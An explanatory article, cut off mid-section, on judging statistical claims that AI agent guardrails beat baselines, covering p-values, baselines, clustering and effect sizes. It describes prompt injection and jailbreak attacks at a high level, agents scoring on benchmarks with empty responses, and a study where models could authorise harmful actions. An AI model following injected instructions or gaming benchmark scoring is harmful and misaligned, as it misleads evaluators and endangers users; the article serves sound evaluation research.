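# Statistical claims that a safety system beats its baselines in AI agent evaluations: thresholds, multiple comparisons and effect sizes

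## What does "outperforms the baselines, p below 0.001" claim?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example to send an email or pay a bill, so it can do damage that a plain chatbot cannot. A safety system is anything added to an agent to reduce harmful actions. A typical one is a guardrail, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and blocks the call if it looks dangerous.

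Researchers who propose a new safety system test it against *baselines*, the alternatives someone could use instead. The weakest baseline is the same agent with no protection. A stronger one might be a sentence of safety advice in the agent's instructions, or the best published guardrail. Researchers often report the result in a form like "our system outperforms the baselines (p < 0.001)".

"Outperforms the baselines, p below 0.001" means that the agent took harmful actions less often with the new system than with the baselines, and that gaps that large would be rare if the system made no difference. Many readers also take it to mean that the system works well, but they need information from elsewhere in the paper to judge that.

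### From tasks to rates

An evaluation starts with a set of tasks. Some contain an attack. For example, an agent has to pay an invoice that includes an instruction to send the money to a different account. In other tasks, the agent can go wrong without an attacker. In an example from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), the user's request supports a payment of $30, but the agent is about to enter $300.

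The agent then attempts every task without the safety system and again with it, while researchers keep everything else the same, including the backbone model (the language model on which the agent runs). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* with an agent that does household chores in a 3D simulator. They applied five jailbreak attacks to 300 unsafe instructions, with dangers ranging from fire to poisoning. These attacks reword an instruction or add text to it so that the model carries out what it might otherwise refuse. They then added six guardrails, one at a time, to the same agent.

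Each run is labeled safe or unsafe, and the *unsafe-action rate* is the share of runs labeled unsafe. Papers usually call it the attack success rate when an attacker provoked the harm. With GPT-4o as the backbone model, Wang and colleagues found that harm occurred in 47.74% of attacked runs without a guardrail and in 5.75% with the most protective one, RoboSafe. Their main text reports such rates without p-values, which hardly matters when the gap is 42 points.

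They also ran 300 harmless tasks. RoboSafe intervened on 91% of the harmless instructions, and the agent completed 11% of the tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail. A guardrail that blocks nearly everything will beat almost any baseline on harm, so testing only on attacks cannot show whether a guardrail is careful or indiscriminate.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* tests its guardrail on recorded sequences of agent actions rather than on a live agent, and counts the misaligned ones that the guardrail lets through. This measures detection well enough, but it can't show what the agent would have done after being blocked.

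The word "unsafe" also needs a definition, because papers that use the same terms can define it differently. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), the attack success rate is the share of attack runs in which the injected instruction achieves its intended effect. An independent check determines this, regardless of the defence's own alerts, so an alert raised after the damage still counts as a failure. The paper's "defense success rate" is the share of all other attack runs, including those in which the agent ignored the attack without help. A defence could score 90% with an agent that would have resisted 90% of the attacks anyway, so the figure means little without the rate for the same agent without the defence.

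*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) uses "attack success rate" differently, to mean the share of runs that an LLM judge (a language model used as a scorer) labels unsafe after reading the full log. The paper separately counts runs in which the agent called a tool from a predefined unsafe list. The two numbers can differ for the same runs.

An unsafe rate also depends on which runs are counted. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) compares agents built on different models and reports unsafe rates from 49% to 73%, with p < 0.001 for one of the comparisons involving o3-mini, which had the highest rate. Those rates cover only the runs that got far enough for harm to be possible. By the LLM judge's count, about 35–49% of tasks failed earlier, typically because the agent could not navigate a website or log in. The unsafe rates would be much lower if they were calculated over all runs.

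### A constructed example

The following example is fictional, and later sections also use it for their calculations. A team runs an agent on 100 attack tasks, five times per task without protection and five times per task with a new guardrail.

| | Unsafe runs | Safe runs | Total runs | Unsafe-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no protection) | 150 | 350 | 500 | 30% |
| With the guardrail | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20% |

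The guardrail's *effect size*, meaning the size of the difference, is 10 percentage points here. Subtracting one rate from the other is the simplest way to express it.

Luck could produce such a gap in two ways. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent may fall for an attack on one run and resist it on the next. The tasks chosen for the evaluation may also happen to favor one system. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and researchers want to know how a system would do on that pool. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to that paper, describes the worry that one system was lucky in the questions it got.

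To put a number on luck, the team needs a *null hypothesis*, usually the assumption that there is no difference. Here it would be that the guardrail leaves the unsafe-action rate exactly where it was. If so, all 1,000 runs share a single rate, and the best estimate of it is 250 out of 1,000, or 25%. Two batches of 500 runs at that rate would still rarely give identical results. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance difference between them, is

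√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.0274, or 2.74 percentage points.

The observed gap of 10 points is 3.65 standard errors, so the z-score is 3.65. Under the null hypothesis of no real difference, and if the test's assumptions hold, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction is 0.00026, about one in 3,800. This probability is the *p-value*.

The p-value is 0.00026, so the team can write "p < 0.001". But the calculation treats all the runs as independent observations, although they come from only 100 tasks. This makes 0.00026 a naive p-value, and later sections test whether it is correct.

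### Thresholds and the two ways to be wrong

The 0.001 in the claim may be a *significance threshold*, written alpha, which means the team declares the result significant if the p-value falls below it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that alpha is part of a study's design, so researchers should choose it before they see the data. The p-value is then calculated from the data. If a paper mentions 0.001 only in its results, the threshold may have been 0.05, and the 0.001 may only describe how far below it the p-value fell.

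Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, trace the p-value as a measure of evidence to Ronald Fisher, and the fixed threshold to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who wanted a rule that would limit how often researchers draw wrong conclusions over many studies. Current practice mixes the two approaches, which causes some of the confusion about what a small p-value means.

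The strength of the evidence doesn't jump at the threshold. If the guarded agent had been unsafe in 103 runs and the baseline in 147, the naive p-value would be 0.0013. The team could no longer write "p < 0.001", although the evidence would be almost the same.

A *false positive* occurs when the guardrail makes no difference and the test declares one anyway. With alpha at 0.05, and with the test's assumptions satisfied, this happens in about one in 20 evaluations of useless guardrails. With alpha at 0.001 it happens in one in 1,000. (These rates are for a single comparison. A paper with several baselines makes several, and has to correct for that.)

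The opposite error, a *false negative*, occurs when the guardrail does help but the test fails to detect the improvement. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose the guardrail truly lowers the rate from 30% to 20% and, again, that the runs are independent. An evaluation as large as the constructed one would then reach p < 0.05 about 96% of the time, but p < 0.001 only about 64% of the time. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more real improvements, unless the team also collects more data.

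The smaller the difference a team wants to detect, the more data it needs. In a worked example, Miller finds that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with 80% power, at alpha = 0.05, takes about 969 independent questions. On the same assumptions about how much scores vary, 300 tasks would give 80% power only for differences of about 5.4 points or more. Agent safety benchmarks often have 300 tasks or fewer, so "no significant difference" between two guardrails may just mean that the benchmark was too small to detect one.

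A *confidence interval* is more informative than a p-value because it gives a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. For the constructed example, the naive 95% interval runs from 4.7 to 15.3 percentage points. It uses a standard error of 2.72 points, slightly below the earlier one because it does not assume that the two rates are equal. If the team repeated the whole evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference, provided the assumptions held. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true difference, though most people make this mistake or a similar one. In one survey that Lytsy and colleagues review, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that all six false statements about a confidence interval were false.

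### What the p-value leaves open

The most obvious omission from the claim is the size of the improvement. A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, and a reader cannot separate the two from the p-value alone. Rates of 30% and 29% would have given the same p-value of 0.00026 with about 55,000 runs on each side. The original improvement, from 30% to 20%, would have given a p-value of 0.25 with 50 runs on each side (15 unsafe runs against 10). Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which sets out the position of the American Statistical Association, warn that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value given enough data or precise enough measurement. According to Lytsy and colleagues, 35% of 418 Spanish academic psychologists, a group that knows some statistics, wrongly agreed that a statistically significant result implies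 an important effect.

The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the guardrail does nothing, so it can't also be the probability that this assumption is true. A p-value of 0.00026 therefore doesn't mean there is a 99.97% chance that the guardrail works. If a bug had disconnected the guardrail and the evaluation still produced p = 0.00026, the result would certainly be a false positive. To get from a p-value to the chance that a system works, a reader also needs some idea of how plausible the system was beforehand, which the test doesn't supply. Professional training seems to offer limited protection against this mistake. In another of the surveys that Lytsy and colleagues cover, 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.

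A small p-value also doesn't show that the baseline was strong. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often agents got through an interaction without attempting a forbidden tool call. For GPT-5.2, the share was 31% under neutral instructions and 73% (95% confidence interval 69% to 76%) when the instructions stressed safety. A guardrail tested on that agent under the neutral instructions could beat the baseline with a very small p-value and still do worse than a few extra sentences in the prompt.

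The test also assumes that the labels measure safety correctly. In *Mind the GAP*, Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of interactions under neutral instructions, against 7% for DeepSeek. An agent that does nothing attempts nothing forbidden, so much of Claude's lead in safety came from inactivity. LLM judges also make errors. *OpenAgentSafety* found rare cases in which the judge passed a run as safe while a rule-based check detected real harm, such as a leaked document. If a guardrail makes harmful runs look more innocent to the judge, the measured unsafe-action rate falls and the p-value shrinks with it. Greenland and colleagues point out that a very small p-value shows the data to be unusual under the full set of assumptions, without showing which assumption is wrong. The wrong assumption could be that the guardrail makes no difference, or that the scoring treats both systems alike.

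## Which baselines make the comparison informative?

In the constructed example, the guardrail beat an unprotected agent with a naive p-value of 0.00026. Suppose the team also tests the agent without the guardrail but with one sentence of safety advice in its instructions, and counts 110 unsafe runs out of 500. The guardrail still does better, with 100 unsafe runs, but the gap is only 2 percentage points, and the same calculation gives a p-value of 0.44. Each of these p-values compares the guardrail with one baseline, so anyone who reads "outperforms the baselines (p < 0.001)" needs to find out which baseline the p-value refers to.

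Weak baselines are common in at least one other field. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to speed up fluid simulations. They judged the comparison unfair in 60 (79%) of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method. Some researchers compared a fast, rough machine-learning solver with a slow, precise standard one, although the standard solver also runs faster at lower precision. Others used an inefficient standard method when a much faster one existed. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the stronger baseline won in seven. They chose mostly highly cited articles for the reruns, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. Articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

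### StepGuard against five alternatives

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail of that name against five alternatives. Their full results show how much the choice of baseline matters. Two of their three benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In the third, AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful, and the malicious score measures how far the agent carries it out. Utility and completion refer to harmless tasks. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

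| Defence | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn attack success | AgentHarm malicious score | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn utility | AgentHarm completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 21.2 | 22.8 | 89.7 | 73.3 | 70.9 |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 18.1 | 20.0 | 1.3 | 85.3 | 70.0 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.3 | 15.7 | 14.0 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 67.3 |
| TS-Guard | 6.2 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 92.8 | 70.0 | 58.4 |
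| MetaSecAlign-70B | 1.9 | 9.0 | – | 84.5 | 55.0 | – |
| StepGuard | 1.2 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 90.7 | 66.7 | 52.8 |

On AgentDojo, the attack success rate with StepGuard is 23.9 percentage points lower than with no defence, 5.0 points lower than with TS-Guard (an earlier guardrail) and 0.7 points lower than with MetaSecAlign-70B. In their abstract, Zheng and colleagues report a 77.3% reduction in mean attack success on the two prompt-injection benchmarks, relative to no guardrail. The same calculation gives a reduction of 47.5% relative to TS-Guard and about 4% relative to MetaSecAlign-70B.

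StepGuard has the best figure among the defences in only one of the six columns, but no baseline beats it on both safety and utility on any of the three benchmarks. MetaSecAlign-70B is 0.3 points ahead on AgentDyn attacks, with 11.7 points less utility. ShieldAgent-THU has the lowest malicious score on AgentHarm, but the agent completes only 18.7% of harmless tasks. At least two baselines preserve more utility than StepGuard on every benchmark. The table supports a claim that StepGuard strikes a good balance on prompt injection, which is roughly what Zheng and colleagues conclude, but not a claim that it outperforms all baselines.

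MetaSecAlign-70B is also hard to compare fairly with the guardrails. It is a language model trained to resist injected instructions, so it would normally replace the agent's own model, whereas the guardrails run alongside that model and check its actions. Some of MetaSecAlign-70B's lower utility may come from the difference in models.

### No protection, and doing nothing

A study needs an unprotected agent as a baseline, even though it is the weakest one, because it shows how much danger the test contained and whether the defence reduced it. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared its own defence with ten others on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini. Attacks succeeded in 30.7% of cases with no defence and in 35.2% with Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. A new system could therefore beat Spotlighting on this test without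 improving on an unprotected agent.

A run without a guardrail can show that a respectable-looking result is no improvement. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave a computer-use agent 45 tasks with innocent instructions and a hazard in the environment. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the browser also holds history from other sites that the agent should leave alone. The agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely with their strongest guardrail, the same rate as with no guardrail.

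The guardrail reduced unsafe completions from 17 tasks (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%). It turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had previously ended safely. The other 42 tasks ended as before. In a separate test of 324 individual actions, the guardrail classified 79.9% correctly, but its accuracy was only 50% on the 58 actions that came from these hazardous tasks, which probably explains why it changed so few outcomes.

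As RoboSafe showed, an indiscriminate guardrail can easily beat an unprotected agent. Suppose the guardrail in the constructed example is a script that ends one run in three at random, before the agent does anything. On average it would cut unsafe runs from 150 to 100, the same result as in the example, and 100 unsafe runs would give the same p-value of 0.00026. The script would also stop a third of harmless tasks, but the team would not discover this because it ran only attack tasks.

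A trivial policy, such as blocking every tool call, is a useful baseline. It brings attack success to zero, so a defence has to beat it on harmless tasks. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, the rival systems IsolateGPT and CaMeL both reached 0% attack success. The agent completed 63.5% of harmless tasks with no defence, 30.0% with CaMeL and 6.3% with IsolateGPT. With AgentSys, their own defence, it completed 64.4%, and 0.78% of attacks succeeded. A ranking by attack success alone would put AgentSys behind IsolateGPT, which was not far from blocking everything in this test. Wen and colleagues attribute the rivals' loss of utility to the rigid way they make an agent work. However, the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might lose less utility under the same restrictions.

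An agent can score points on some benchmarks by doing nothing, so researchers should also run the trivial policy on the harmless tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. It succeeded on 38% of them, compared with about 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts an empty response to them as a success. A guardrail that made the GPT-4o agent return only empty responses would therefore appear to improve its utility slightly. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them.

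### A few sentences of advice

Written instructions are the easiest serious alternative to a new safety system. The GPT-5.2 results in *Mind the GAP* showed that this baseline can be hard to beat.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that adds four layers of protection to an agent's scaffold, the software around the model. The layers filter incoming text, check proposed actions, limit access to tools and undo damage. The paper compares this system with no protection, a safety policy written in the agent's system prompt, and two baselines modelled on existing guardrails. It does so in six settings, combining three scaffolds with two modes of one DeepSeek model. In all six, the written policy had a lower attack success rate than both guardrail baselines. In one typical setting, attacks succeeded 49.2% of the time with no protection, about 45% with either guardrail,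 38.7% with the written policy and 26.4% with SafeHarness.

SafeHarness is still clearly the safest of the five, but the size of its lead depends on the baseline. In this setting it reduces attack success by 46% relative to no protection and by 32% relative to the written policy. The abstract gives only average reductions relative to no protection.

Lin and colleagues also report the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely. In the scaffold that pairs the agent with a second model as critic, SafeHarness raised this share from 48.1% to 59.4%, which they present as a gain in usefulness, but the written policy reached 62.3%. In the model's other mode, the policy reached 55.2% and SafeHarness 54.4%. A developer using that scaffold might reasonably prefer the policy, which is much simpler to maintain.

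Advice doesn't always work this well, and it is hard to predict when it will. The sandwich defence, a common technique, repeats the user's original request after the untrusted text. When Wen and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, it cut attack success from 30.7% to 14.7%. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried it with GPT-4o, and attack success fell only from 56.2% to 54.1%. A study that compares its system only with weak advice hasn't shown that the system would beat better advice.

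Longer instructions aren't necessarily stronger either. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) gave agents on weaker models either a procedure of about 5,200 characters or a single sentence telling them to verify that their changes had been saved. With the sentence, agents completed 4 in 20 healthcare administration tasks, up from 2 in 20. With the long procedure, the average score fell slightly, from 0.431 to 0.393. Two extra successes could easily be luck, and the study measured task success rather than safety, so this is only a reason to test a short instruction alongside a long one.

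### Removing a part, and equal computation

When a system with several parts beats its baselines, readers want to know which part caused the improvement. Researchers investigate this with an *ablation*, in which they remove one component and rerun the evaluation.

The main components of AgentSys are isolation, a validator and a sanitizer. Each tool result goes to a separate worker agent, which returns only a short piece of structured data, so the original text never enters the main agent's memory. The validator checks any further tool calls that a worker proposes. If it rejects a call, the sanitizer deletes text that looks like instructions, and the worker tries again. Wen and colleagues found that isolation alone cut attack success from 30.7% to 2.2%. Adding the validator and sanitizer cut it further to 0.78% and raised utility from 56.1% to 64.4%. So isolation provides most of the protection,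 and the other two components mainly recover utility lost to isolation.

Removing one component in an ablation can greatly increase the use of another. When Wen and colleagues removed the validator, attack success fell further, to 0.18%, and utility dropped to 50.9%. Without a validator to flag problems, this version sanitized every tool result, so the lower attack success need not mean that the validator had made the agent less safe.

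Researchers can also replace a component instead of removing it. Mou and colleagues put the same guardrail model, TS-Guard, into two frameworks. One aborts the task when the guardrail raises an alarm, and the other passes the guardrail's explanation to the agent and lets it try again. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attack success was about 1% in both, but utility was 20.8% with the first framework and 42.8% with the second. The first framework also has a separate input filter, which may account for part of the difference, but the result suggests that the response to an alarm greatly affects utility.

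Zheng and colleagues similarly compared StepGuard's new training method with the standard one. On AgentDojo, a version trained with the standard method let through slightly fewer attacks than StepGuard (0.9% against 1.2%) but had lower utility (85.3% against 90.7%). The new method therefore improved utility but does not explain StepGuard's low attack success rate.

Improvements that come from extra computation can also be mistaken for the effect of a better design. For example, an agent that gets five attempts at a task may beat a better-designed agent that gets only one. Kapoor and colleagues, in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), argue that agent evaluations must control for cost, because otherwise researchers can top a leaderboard by building extremely expensive agents. They also introduced three simple baseline agents. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on cheaper testing of coding agents, cites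 their work for the finding that repeated sampling can confound comparisons between agent designs.

Johnson and Naimi's results allow a rough estimate of this effect. On 25 tasks that involved requesting an insurer's approval for treatment, an agent with a general procedure passed 40% in single attempts. With a checklist written for each case, it passed 68% in single attempts and 84% when a selection rule chose among five attempts. The extra attempts therefore account for 16 points of the 44-point gap between 40% and 84%.

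A guardrail also uses extra computation, since it reads and reasons about every tool call. StepGuard generates about 825 tokens (word fragments) per AgentDojo task. A suitable control would use a similar number of tokens on something simple, such as asking an ordinary model with a plain prompt whether each call is safe. The Qwen3-4B row in the table comes close to this, because Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard from this general-purpose model. Used as a guardrail without that training, Qwen3-4B reduced attack success from 25.1% to 12.3%, which is a little over half of StepGuard's total improvement, and the training accounts for the rest.

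### Testing an existing guardrail fairly

The best existing guardrail is the most useful baseline for someone who already uses a guardrail, because it shows whether switching is worthwhile. It is also the easiest baseline to get wrong, because a guardrail's performance depends heavily on the test conditions.

Attack success depends heavily on the agent's backbone model, so the systems being compared have to share one. Mou and colleagues measured attack success on AgentDojo without any defence and found 56.2% for an agent built on GPT-4o and 17.6% for one built on Qwen2.5-14B. A guardrail that did nothing on the Qwen agent would therefore appear to cut attack success by more than two-thirds if the baseline were an unprotected GPT-4o agent. The scaffold and the set of attacks have to match too, as they did in the household tests by Wang and colleagues. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes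 shared software for running agents on many benchmarks. The software keeps the scaffold separate from the benchmark and records tokens and cost, which makes it easier to keep conditions equal. Even when every system faces the same attacks, a defence tested only on fixed attacks may do worse against attackers who adapt to it.

For the same reasons, researchers should rerun baselines under their own conditions instead of copying figures from earlier papers. Mou and colleagues reported attack success of 1.2% and 1.8% on AgentDojo for agents that used TS-Guard with feedback. When Zheng and colleagues ran TS-Guard with a different agent model, attack success was 6.2%. If they had copied the 1.2%, StepGuard would have appeared exactly as good as TS-Guard. In other cases, copying could make a new system look better than it is.

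Changing the benchmark can have an even larger effect. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested DeAction, a guardrail for computer-use agents whose developers had reported 84% accuracy on their own benchmark. On the OSGuard benchmark, with the same underlying Claude model, it reached 58%. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since OSGuard uses three labels and the original benchmark mainly separates aligned from misaligned actions. But a plain prompt on the same Claude model scored 60.2% under OSGuard's rules, so DeAction's design gave no visible advantage on OSGuard. DeAction also recognised only 21% of the unsafe actions, against 48% for the plain prompt.

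A baseline named after a published system may not faithfully reproduce it. LlamaFirewall is an open-source guardrail system that combines an input filter with a check on the agent's reasoning. In the GPT-4o tests by Mou and colleagues, it reduced attack success from 56.2% to 3.0%. In the typical SafeHarness setting described above, the baseline labelled LlamaFirewall reduced it only from 49.2% to 44.8%. The two studies used different benchmarks and attacks, which may explain much of the difference. However, Lin and colleagues also rebuilt LlamaFirewall's core approach from components that it shared with their own system. This was a sensible way to try to isolate the effect of how deeply a defence is built into the agent, but the result is only weak evidence of how SafeHarness compares with the released version of LlamaFirewall.

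Tuning effort is harder to check. Researchers usually spend months adjusting their own system and may run a rival's once with default settings. Tests by Wang and colleagues illustrate how much one setting can matter. EMBGuard, one of their six guardrails, can judge an instruction from the text alone or with the camera image added. When it checked instructions before the agent made a plan, harm occurred in 19.7% of attacked runs with text alone and in 32.4% with the image added. Most people would expect the extra information to help, so a team could choose the worse setting in good faith and overstate its own system's advantage over EMBGuard.

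Zheng and colleagues took some care to avoid this. In their tests of individual judgments, they used the official prompts for specialised guardrails where these existed. For guardrails that can also return a verdict between safe and unsafe, they counted that verdict first as safe and then as unsafe, and reported whichever result was better for the guardrail. Choices like these reduce the risk of understating a baseline's performance, so a win over it is more informative.

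McGreivy and Hakim's first rule for fair comparisons is to compare two solvers at equal accuracy or at equal speed. The equivalent for guardrails would be to compare attack success at equal utility, or utility at equal attack success. If a guardrail has an adjustable threshold, researchers can tune it until the agent completes as many harmless tasks as it does with the new system, and count the attacks that get through. StepGuard and TS-Guard come close to equal utility on AgentDojo without any adjustment. TS-Guard's utility is 2.1 points higher, and StepGuard's attack success rate is 5.0 points lower.

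## What counts as one independent observation?

The naive p-value of 0.00026 in the constructed example comes from counting five runs of one task as five separate pieces of evidence. If the task contains a scam email so crude that the agent never falls for it, all five runs will have safe outcomes, and the last four will add almost no information to the first.

Two observations are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. Repeated runs of one task aren't independent because they differ only in the randomness of the model's text. Paraphrases of one attack usually aren't independent either. If an injected instruction is reworded ten ways, the requested tool call stays the same, so an agent that resists one wording will probably resist most of the others. Wang and colleagues put each unsafe instruction in their household tests through five jailbreak attacks,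 so anything odd about one instruction affects five runs.

Results from several models on the same tasks are not fully independent either, though this is less obvious. Even when the models are quite different, most have more trouble with a well-hidden injection than with a clumsy one.

Statisticians call a group of observations that resemble one another a *cluster*. When clusters are equal in size, clustering does not change the estimated rates. The unsafe-action rates in the example are still 30% and 20%, but the team knows them less precisely than the naive calculation implies.

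### Reworking the constructed example

The correction depends on the *intra-cluster correlation*, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It normally lies between 0 (runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks) and 1 (all runs of a task end the same way).

In the example, assume a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task. The unprotected agent is unsafe in 30% of runs overall, but its chance of being unsafe on another run of a task is 72% if the first run was unsafe and 12% if it was safe.

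The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intra-cluster correlation,

where m is the number of runs per task. With five runs per task, it is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by √3.4, or 1.84, from 2.74 to 5.05 percentage points. The gap of 10 points is then 1.98 standard errors instead of 3.65, and the p-value rises from 0.00026 to about 0.048.

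Dividing 500 by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. The 500 runs of each system contain about as much information as 147 independent ones. The result depends strongly on the correlation:

| Intra-cluster correlation | Design effect | Effective runs per system | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 500 | 2.74 | 0.00026 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 278 | 3.67 | 0.0065 |
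| 0.6 | 3.4 | 147 | 5.05 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 100 | 6.12 | 0.10 |

The last row is the same as counting each task once. A reader who knows the number of tasks but not the correlation can use it as a cautious limit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for one set of measurements. It calculates the confidence intervals as if it had 52 observations, one for each prompt, because the individual judgments on 670 generated answers had not been kept.

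Both systems faced the same 100 tasks, which helps the team, but the calculation so far has ignored this. In a *paired comparison*, the team averages each system's five runs on each task, subtracts one system's average from the other's, and analyses the 100 differences. If a task is hard for both systems, the difficulty largely cancels out.

How much pairing helps depends on a second correlation, between the two systems' task averages. When the two sets of averages vary about equally, pairing multiplies the variance of the gap by one minus that correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 5.05 to 3.57 points, so the gap is 2.80 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.005. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 3.0 to 17.0 points, compared with 4.7 to 15.3 in the naive calculation.

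The guardrail still passes the 0.05 and 0.01 thresholds, but the team can no longer write "p < 0.001". That would require a correlation of about 0.64 between the systems. Both correlations are assumptions here, but a real team can estimate them from its own data. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it needs no extra runs and scores on the same questions tend to correlate even across unrelated models.

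### The clustered standard error

In practice, researchers rarely calculate the design effect first. They use a *clustered standard error*, which takes the resemblance between runs directly from the data and also works when tasks have different numbers of runs. For a single system, Miller gives it as

SE(clustered) = √( SE(naive)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ).

Here n is the total number of runs, sᵢ is the score of run i (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe) and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs of the same task.

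With an average of 0.3, an unsafe run deviates by +0.7 and a safe run by −0.3. A task with five unsafe runs has 20 ordered pairs and contributes 20 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 9.8. A task with five safe runs contributes 20 × 0.09, or 1.8. A task with one unsafe run and four safe ones contributes −0.6, because the negative products from its safe-unsafe pairs outweigh the positive products from its safe-safe pairs. If the positive and negative contributions cancel across all tasks, the sum is zero and the naive formula is correct. With the correlation of 0.6, the sum is 252, and the standard error of the baseline's 30% rises from 2.05 to 3.78 points.

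For a paired comparison, researchers apply the same method to the differences between the two systems. With only a handful of clusters, the method tends to understate the uncertainty.

Miller compared the two formulas on results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the variance was about nine times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, is the most similar of the three to a set of paraphrased attacks. Its ratio was 1.88, so its 2,500 answers carried about as much information as 700 independent ones.

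Even a low correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size if the clusters are large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in 8,830 responses by eight Gemini models to 350 prompts. The intra-cluster correlation was 0.171, but each prompt had about 25 responses, so the design effect was 5.15. The effective sample was about 1,716 responses, and the naive confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main findings held when tested at the prompt level.

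Strong results often hold up when the analysis accounts for clustering. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the main tests treated each combination of prompt and model as independent. One test compared a single answer with a majority vote over three answers, using 444 combinations from only 141 prompts. The vote corrected 86 wrong molecular formulas and made 6 right ones wrong, a net gain of 80. The researchers then ran a *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole prompts at random, along with every model's answers to them, and recalculates the result. The net gain stayed positive in all 10,000 repetitions, with a 95% interval from 62 to 99. A paper that ignores clustering may therefore still be right, but readers can't tell until someone redoes the analysis.

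### What repeated runs are good for

Repeated runs measure performance on each task more precisely, which matters because agents perform inconsistently. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues ran hundreds of agent configurations five times each on four scientific tasks. In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished the task on some runs but not on others. They conclude that a reliable comparison needs about five runs of each configuration.

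Even five may be too few when the differences are small. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Runs of the same pairing typically differed more from one another than the six pairings' averages did. In comparisons based on three runs per pairing, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

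Extra runs help only up to a point, because they can't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of tasks. Miller gives an example where a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

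If the team in the constructed example ran every task 50 times and got the same two rates, the naive p-value would fall to about 10⁻³⁰, but the clustered p-value, before pairing, would fall only from 0.048 to 0.036. Even with pairing, unlimited runs would leave the p-value at about 0.0014. Enlarging the benchmark from 100 to 140 tasks, with five runs each, would be enough to reach 0.001 if the rates and correlations stayed the same.

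### Ten prompts and 2,460 runs

*A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of p-value can differ. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn trained versions of one language model on different sets of principles. One set describes a virtuous agent that uses its own judgment, and another describes a subordinate agent that defers to human authority. They gave each version ten prompts in which it could authorise something harmful, such as shipping a contaminated lot, and ran each prompt 240 times per version (270 for two of the prompts).

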